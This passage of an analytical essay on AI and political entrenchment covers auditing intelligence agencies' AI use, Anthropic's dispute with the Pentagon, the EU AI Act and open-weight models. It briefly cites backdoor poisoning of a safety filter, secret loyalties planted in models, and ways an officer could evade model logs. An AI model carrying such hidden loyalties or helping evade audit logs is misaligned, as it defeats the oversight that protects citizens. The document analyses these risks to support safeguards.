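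Paragon says it offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether its system had been used on Cancellato, and ended its Italian contracts when they declined, according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*. Italian officials give a different account of how the contracts ended, and Paragon had a reputation to protect. Intelligence sources called the proposed inspection "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology" and incompatible with national security, according to Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*.

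There is a good case for some secrecy. Logs identify lawful targets, who could flee or destroy evidence if they found out, and a foreign company should not learn whom a state is watching. These concerns limit who should do the inspection, but they do not rule out an Italian forensic expert who has a security clearance and reports to a court.

There may be less to inspect in other countries. Privacy International found that even when the British government regulates AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules, and the group suspects that the agencies use AI with few restrictions or consequences as a result. The agencies are still subject to surveillance law, which requires independent judges to review the most intrusive warrants, but a warrant to collect someone's messages does not by itself record what a model later did with them.

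### An example: which entries would reveal the abuse

Suppose an election is due on 11 October, and an inspector visits the security service on the first day of each quarter. This hypothetical case resembles the surveillance of the Polish campaign chief Krzysztof Brejza.

| Date | Entry in the records | What looks wrong | First outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | An officer applies to tap the phone of "a consultant suspected of invoice fraud" | The application omits that the consultant runs the opposition's campaign | Judge, 14 April |
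| 2 May | The officer asks a model to list the target's contacts and what they discuss | The request goes beyond invoices | Inspector, 1 July |
| 9 June | The officer searches the messages for "rally", "candidates" and "TV debate" | These words have no link to fraud | Inspector, 1 July |
| 20 August | The officer sends a summary to an adviser in a minister's office | The adviser has no role in a fraud case | Inspector, 1 October |

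The judge could stop the operation on the first day, but only if the application had to state the target's political role. The June search is the first clear evidence of abuse. An inspector who reads it on 1 July can intervene before the summary reaches the minister's office. If inspections took place only once a year, in December, nobody outside the service would read any of these requests until after the election.

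The inspector also has to find the right entries. If the service makes 200,000 requests a year and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take almost four officer-years. If 40 of those requests belong to the political operation, an inspector who reads a random 1% has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of seeing at least one. A better method would be to check every request that concerns a politician, journalist or judge, and to have a language model compare the rest with their approved purposes. That model should not come from the service or its supplier. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter, and advises governments to obtain their evaluation tools independently.

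An officer could avoid the model's log by copying the messages to a laptop and using an open-weight model there. The database that holds the messages therefore needs its own log, which would show the copying. No log would record the officer reading a summary on screen and telling the minister about it in person.

### Testing public chatbots from outside

Researchers can test a public chatbot without anyone's permission by asking it the same political questions repeatedly and recording the answers. Metaxa and Engler proposed in August 2026 that researchers do this continuously, because nobody can later recover what a chatbot would have said last month. Their system, AI Watchman, asks about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded GPT-5 refusing to answer questions on abortion more often than usual.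 Refusals returned to their usual level a week later, and the cause is unknown.

Chatbots' answers vary randomly, so Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Even that may be too few to detect a change on a single question. If a chatbot's refusal rate rises from 10% to 30%, 20 repetitions would on average show an increase from two refusals to six, which could easily be chance. Across 50 related questions, each asked 20 times, refusals would rise from about 100 to 300, which is very unlikely to be chance.

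Metaxa and Engler describe cost as the most immediate barrier. Asking five chatbots 300 questions, 20 times each, every week would produce 1.56 million answers a year. At the model prices assumed earlier for fake comments, a rough estimate of the cost is £7,800 for 300-word answers, or £78,000 in ten languages. Web searches and staff would add to that, but a university could afford it. The companies might be a bigger obstacle, since some social media firms have taken researchers to court. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect this kind of testing.

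Public testing would probably catch a broad change, such as a chatbot that stopped discussing a corruption scandal. But chatbots increasingly remember personal details and earlier conversations, so testing could miss answers tailored to particular users. It might also miss a loyalty as narrow as the one Lamerton and Roger planted, and the public can't test a system that only officials use.

### When the incumbent controls the auditor

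An incumbent can appoint a loyal inspector, cut an independent one's budget or withhold files. A captured auditor may be worse than none, because the government can cite its approval when critics object. Governments can also use model audits to pressure developers, as EPIC warned about the draft US contract terms.

One remedy is to let the opposition lead the inspection. Italian law reserves the chair of COPASIR for the opposition, and Lorenzo Guerini, the chair during the Graphite inquiry, belongs to the opposition Democratic Party. He had no obvious reason to protect the government, but the committee lacked the powers of a full parliamentary inquiry, and members had to notify the prime minister before they visited the agencies. The committee could still defend its account in public. When Paragon disputed that account, the committee voted unanimously to declassify the transcript of the company's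 hearing. An opposition chair may exaggerate for political gain, so the chair's conclusions need evidence that others can check.

Having several auditors helps if different people choose them. If each of three auditors independently has a 60% chance of being loyal to the government, the chance that all three are loyal is about 22%. If one minister appoints all three, that chance could be close to 60%. The Italian case supports having several auditors. WhatsApp discovered the attacks, Citizen Lab examined phones, and prosecutors later confirmed that Cancellato had been hacked, which the parliamentary committee had not done. The Italian government controlled neither WhatsApp nor Citizen Lab, but neither could read the agencies' logs, so they could show that an attack had happened but not who ordered it.

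Records that nobody can secretly delete make it harder to keep information from an auditor. Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so removing an entry breaks the chain. If the service sends the latest fingerprint to a court every day, it can't secretly rebuild the chain later. If the court also holds an encrypted copy of the log, it doesn't need the service to hand it over. These measures can't reveal an operation that nobody logged. Permanent records also create a privacy risk, because a future government could misuse them. The log should therefore keep the officer's name, the target, the request and the legal basis, while the service deletes the intercepted messages when the law requires.

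A law could also require agencies to publish their records after a fixed time, for example five years, with the names of innocent people removed. Publication would not depend on an auditor's decision, so an incumbent could not keep the records secret just by capturing the auditor. Officers who expect to outlast the government might then hesitate to sign an improper order. But one or two elections could pass before the records are published, and a parliament that the incumbent controls could extend the deadline.

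Telling the targets of surveillance is often quicker. A politician who is told about a wiretap three months after it ends can complain to a court, as Nikos Androulakis did in Greece. The government does not choose who is notified, but it usually decides when secrecy is no longer necessary, so a judge would have to approve any delay for this safeguard to work.

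## Rules on who may use which AI, and for what

Access rules limit who may use an AI system and for what. They are meant to prevent abuse, whereas an audit can catch it only after it has begun. Developers set some of these rules through contracts, identity checks and the order in which customers get new models, and states set others through export controls and bans. Several of the rules barely restrain an incumbent government because they target other people.

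### How each kind of rule works

The simplest rule is a contract term. The customer accepts a usage policy, and the developer can end the contract if the customer breaks it. The developer first has to detect the breach, which is much easier on its own servers than on a government's classified network.

Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its models through its programming interface. Such identity checks would hinder a marketing firm that tries to return under a new name after a ban, as the operators of High Five apparently did. They would do less to stop a ministry, which can show genuine papers or buy access through a contractor. The checks also create a list of users, and prosecutors could demand it to find out which journalists or activists use a model.

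In a staged release, a developer gives a strong model to a few trusted customers first. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it announced in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work. Government partners were among those who got access before the public, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Anthropic had good reason to restrict access, because a model that finds security flaws is dangerous if attackers get it. But staged release also means that the executive gets the strongest models before opposition parties and newspapers do.

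Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before it sells abroad. Israel licenses exports of Pegasus, but Poland, Hungary and Mexico still obtained it. The United States put NSO, which makes Pegasus, on a trade blacklist in 2021, after most of the abuses described earlier. Export controls also don't restrain the government that administers them.

A statutory ban applies to the user, whichever supplier they choose. It is the only one of these rules a court can enforce directly against a ministry, but a parliament that the incumbent controls can repeal it.

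### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) produced the most detailed public record of pressure on a contract term. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

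American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and strikes targets without a human decision.

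In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

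On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that otherwise he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

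The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had written the memo justifying the designation. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

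More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes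 to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about terms | Yes, because its restrictions could stop Claude from working as the military needs |
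| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

The laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. In response to a similar argument, Lin wrote that the restrictions had also been in place for two years without causing trouble, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the press.

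The government may have had both motives. A refusal of essential terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a contractor could not use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. The breadth of the measures is therefore better evidence of punishment than the designation itself, which is all the appeals court had to judge.

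The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once blocked tasks for government users. In one such incident in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

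The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought Congress was targeting "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The majority thought Anthropic's motive was irrelevant and focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that any contractor that openly enforces restrictive terms could now count as a risk. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson made much the same point. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

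After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling had blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and they had not decided by 20 November. On that date Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would agree to rehear it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

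### What rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work a few days before. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, as well as autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced extra wording in March 2026 against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

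As written, OpenAI's amended terms were close to one of Anthropic's two prohibitions. But OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, which the government can reinterpret or change, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed the use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was a competitor writing on the day Anthropic lost its government business. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can check how the Pentagon applies the terms.

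### Whether a supplier should be able to set limits

An elected government has good reason not to let a supplier's policy bind it, because voters can remove a minister but not a chief executive. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either prohibition. If that is accurate, a private firm would have had a say in urgent military decisions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

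A supplier does not have to sell help with uses it considers abusive. According to the Society for the Rule of Law, former national security officials told the appeals court that the government was free to choose another product but not to punish Anthropic for its speech or its beliefs about dangerous uses.

These principles are compatible as long as either side can refuse to do business with the other. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The principles conflict when a supplier that refuses would lose much more than the contract. A company that could lose customers across the economy will probably accept the government's terms, and limits protect nobody if no company dares to defend them. Anthropic made a similar argument in its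 request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The dispute matters for entrenchment because the next request a company wants to refuse could involve a list of opposition donors, and the company would decide knowing what happened to Anthropic. The dispute itself was not about elections, and none of the court findings concerns surveillance of Trump's opponents.

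Anthropic's limits would also have been hard to enforce. Since the company could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, it would have learned of a breach only from a leak, an inspector or a court case. A contract term like this gives a reluctant official a reason to object and a whistleblower a rule to cite, but it does not technically prevent a breach.

### Why "lawful" decides little

A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to the local radio station WFMD. How much that rules out depends on what counts as surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have taken the view that they don't need one to buy similar data from a broker, because anyone can buy it. In 2024 the National Security Agency confirmed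 that it bought some Americans' internet records without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to close this gap, but the Senate did not.

Suppose an agency wants to know who organises for the opposition. It buys location data and finds 5,000 phones that were at three or more opposition rallies. It looks up where each phone is overnight, matches the addresses to names in commercial records, and has a model read the owners' public posts and rank the likely organisers. The agency needs a judge's approval only to read private messages. Another federal law, the Privacy Act, restricts the records agencies keep on how people use their right to free speech, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement, and the people on the list would have to find out about it before they could sue.

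Under an "any lawful use" term, an AI supplier would have little ground to object until the last step. Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance, which protected only Americans, could have covered the earlier steps. But neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would clearly have covered surveillance of thirty named rivals, which is not "mass" surveillance, or a search for mistakes in 2,000 donors' tax returns.

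A supplier that allows "any lawful use" of its AI permits even more where national law is weaker. In Hungary, ministers could approve surveillance themselves, so a supplier with these terms would have left almost every decision to the people it might need to restrain.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union has put some limits directly into law. A national parliament cannot repeal the EU AI Act of 2024, so an incumbent who controls one still has to reckon with it. These are the prohibitions most relevant to entrenchment:

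| Prohibited use | How it could protect political competition | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people by their behaviour or character, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | Stops a government from denying services to disloyal citizens | Assessments for a specific lawful purpose |
| Inferring political opinions from biometric data, such as faces | Stops cameras from sorting a crowd by presumed politics | Inferring opinions from posts, messages or donations |
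| Collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | Makes it harder to identify every protester | Databases built in other ways, such as from identity documents |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Stops police from treating activists as future offenders on that basis alone | Supporting a human assessment that rests on facts linked to a crime |
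| Identifying people by their faces live in public places for law enforcement | Protects people at demonstrations | Searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

Police need a national law and prior approval from a judge or an independent authority to run the permitted live searches, though in an emergency they can start the search and apply for approval within 24 hours. Searches of recorded footage fall outside the prohibition and are legal under other conditions.

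The AI Act's largest gap is its exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers the cases where incumbents have most often abused surveillance. The official wiretap on Nikos Androulakis in Greece, for example, was a national security measure. Human rights law and national law still apply to such spying, and the Act still applies to any use of the same system for ordinary policing.

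The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, have been possible since August 2025, but each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The Act also classes AI meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as "high-risk", along with many police systems. These systems are legal but subject to duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

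Hungary tested the prohibitions almost immediately. In March 2025 Orbán's majority in parliament passed a law that let police ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, which was only a minor offence. Civil liberties groups argued that using facial recognition this way broke the AI Act, because the offence was far from the serious crimes the Act lists. That depended partly on whether matching photographs soon after an event counts as live identification. In June a very large crowd marched despite the ban. The crowd did more to defeat the measure than the AI Act, which had produced no penalty by then.

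### Giving other institutions strong AI too

A country can ensure that the institutions that check the executive also have AI, instead of restricting what the executive can do with it. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, proposed giving frontier AI to legislatures, courts and investigative journalists. She worries that checks and balances evolved for human speeds. If a ministry can produce decisions a thousand times faster, a committee with ten staff will not be able to read them all.

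AI would clearly help a committee read a stack of draft rules, a newspaper read a large leak, or a court read a long record of evidence.

Access to data is a harder problem. The first federal searches flagged roughly 4,200 voters in seven states. If an AI agent could check each of them for $1 to $4, the price Lermen and colleagues paid for an online investigation, an opposition party could check them all for $4,200 to $16,800. But the proof of citizenship that Texas counties found was in driving-licence records, which an opposition party cannot search. A strong model is therefore most useful to institutions that can also compel disclosure, such as courts and some parliamentary committees. An opposition party or newspaper gains less unless someone gives it the records.

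Who buys the AI also matters, because a legislature or court that gets its AI through the executive could lose it over a dispute that doesn't involve them. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, part of the executive, to provide Claude to all three branches of the US government. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic six months later, the administration immediately suspended the company's models on a shared government platform. Legislatures and courts would be safer with their own AI budgets and contracts.

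Wider access is risky because an opposition party can also use a strong model to run fake supporters, and a model that finds security flaws becomes more dangerous with every additional user. But ordinary public models are probably good enough for reading documents, so developers could restrict their most dangerous models and parliaments would still have AI for that work. A developer could also promise to sell to all main parties and news organisations on the same terms and from the same date as to the government. Nothing in the Mythos release suggests that Anthropic has made such a promise.

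### Using several suppliers

If a ministry depends on one AI company, a hidden loyalty or a mistake in that company's model affects everything the ministry uses AI for. If it uses models from different developers, officials or auditors can run the same voter list through two of them and examine the cases where the models disagree. Hadshar prefers a similar arrangement internationally, in which a governing body contracts several competing developers instead of having one project build all advanced AI.

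Having several suppliers also addresses much of the government's complaint about Anthropic. A military that can switch to another model within a week has little to fear from one company's conditions and no need to punish the company. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so switching that quickly would require preparation.

But the same competition weakens every supplier's limits. Hegseth could reject Anthropic's terms because other companies were willing to take its place. Similarly, if one model refuses an official's request, the official can look for a more permissive one. Having several suppliers protects a government from relying on a bad model, but it does little to protect citizens if the government itself is bad. A limit on surveillance has to apply to every supplier to be effective, and a law can do this while one company's contract can't.

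### What open-weight models do to these rules

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer enforce most of its rules on who uses the model and for what. When strangers are sharing copies, a licence that forbids surveillance is hard to enforce and identity checks are useless. Staged release still delays access to a capability, but only until an open-weight model matches it. Export controls cannot recall a file that is already on thousands of computers, though they can still limit the advanced chips needed to run it for millions of people. But a security service that wants to read the messages of a few dozen rivals needs very few chips, and a government that could afford the Pegasus spyware could buy them.

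Statutory bans still apply to downloaded models, because they cover what the user does. A ministry that infers people's politics from their faces breaks the AI Act whether it rents the model or downloads it. The ban is harder to enforce if the ministry downloads the model, however, because no supplier holds a second set of records that a court could demand. The evidence would have to come from the ministry's own logs, its data purchases, or an employee.

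Open-weight models also make wider access more secure. A newspaper or opposition party that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to tell a company what it is investigating, and no president can order its supplier to cut it off.
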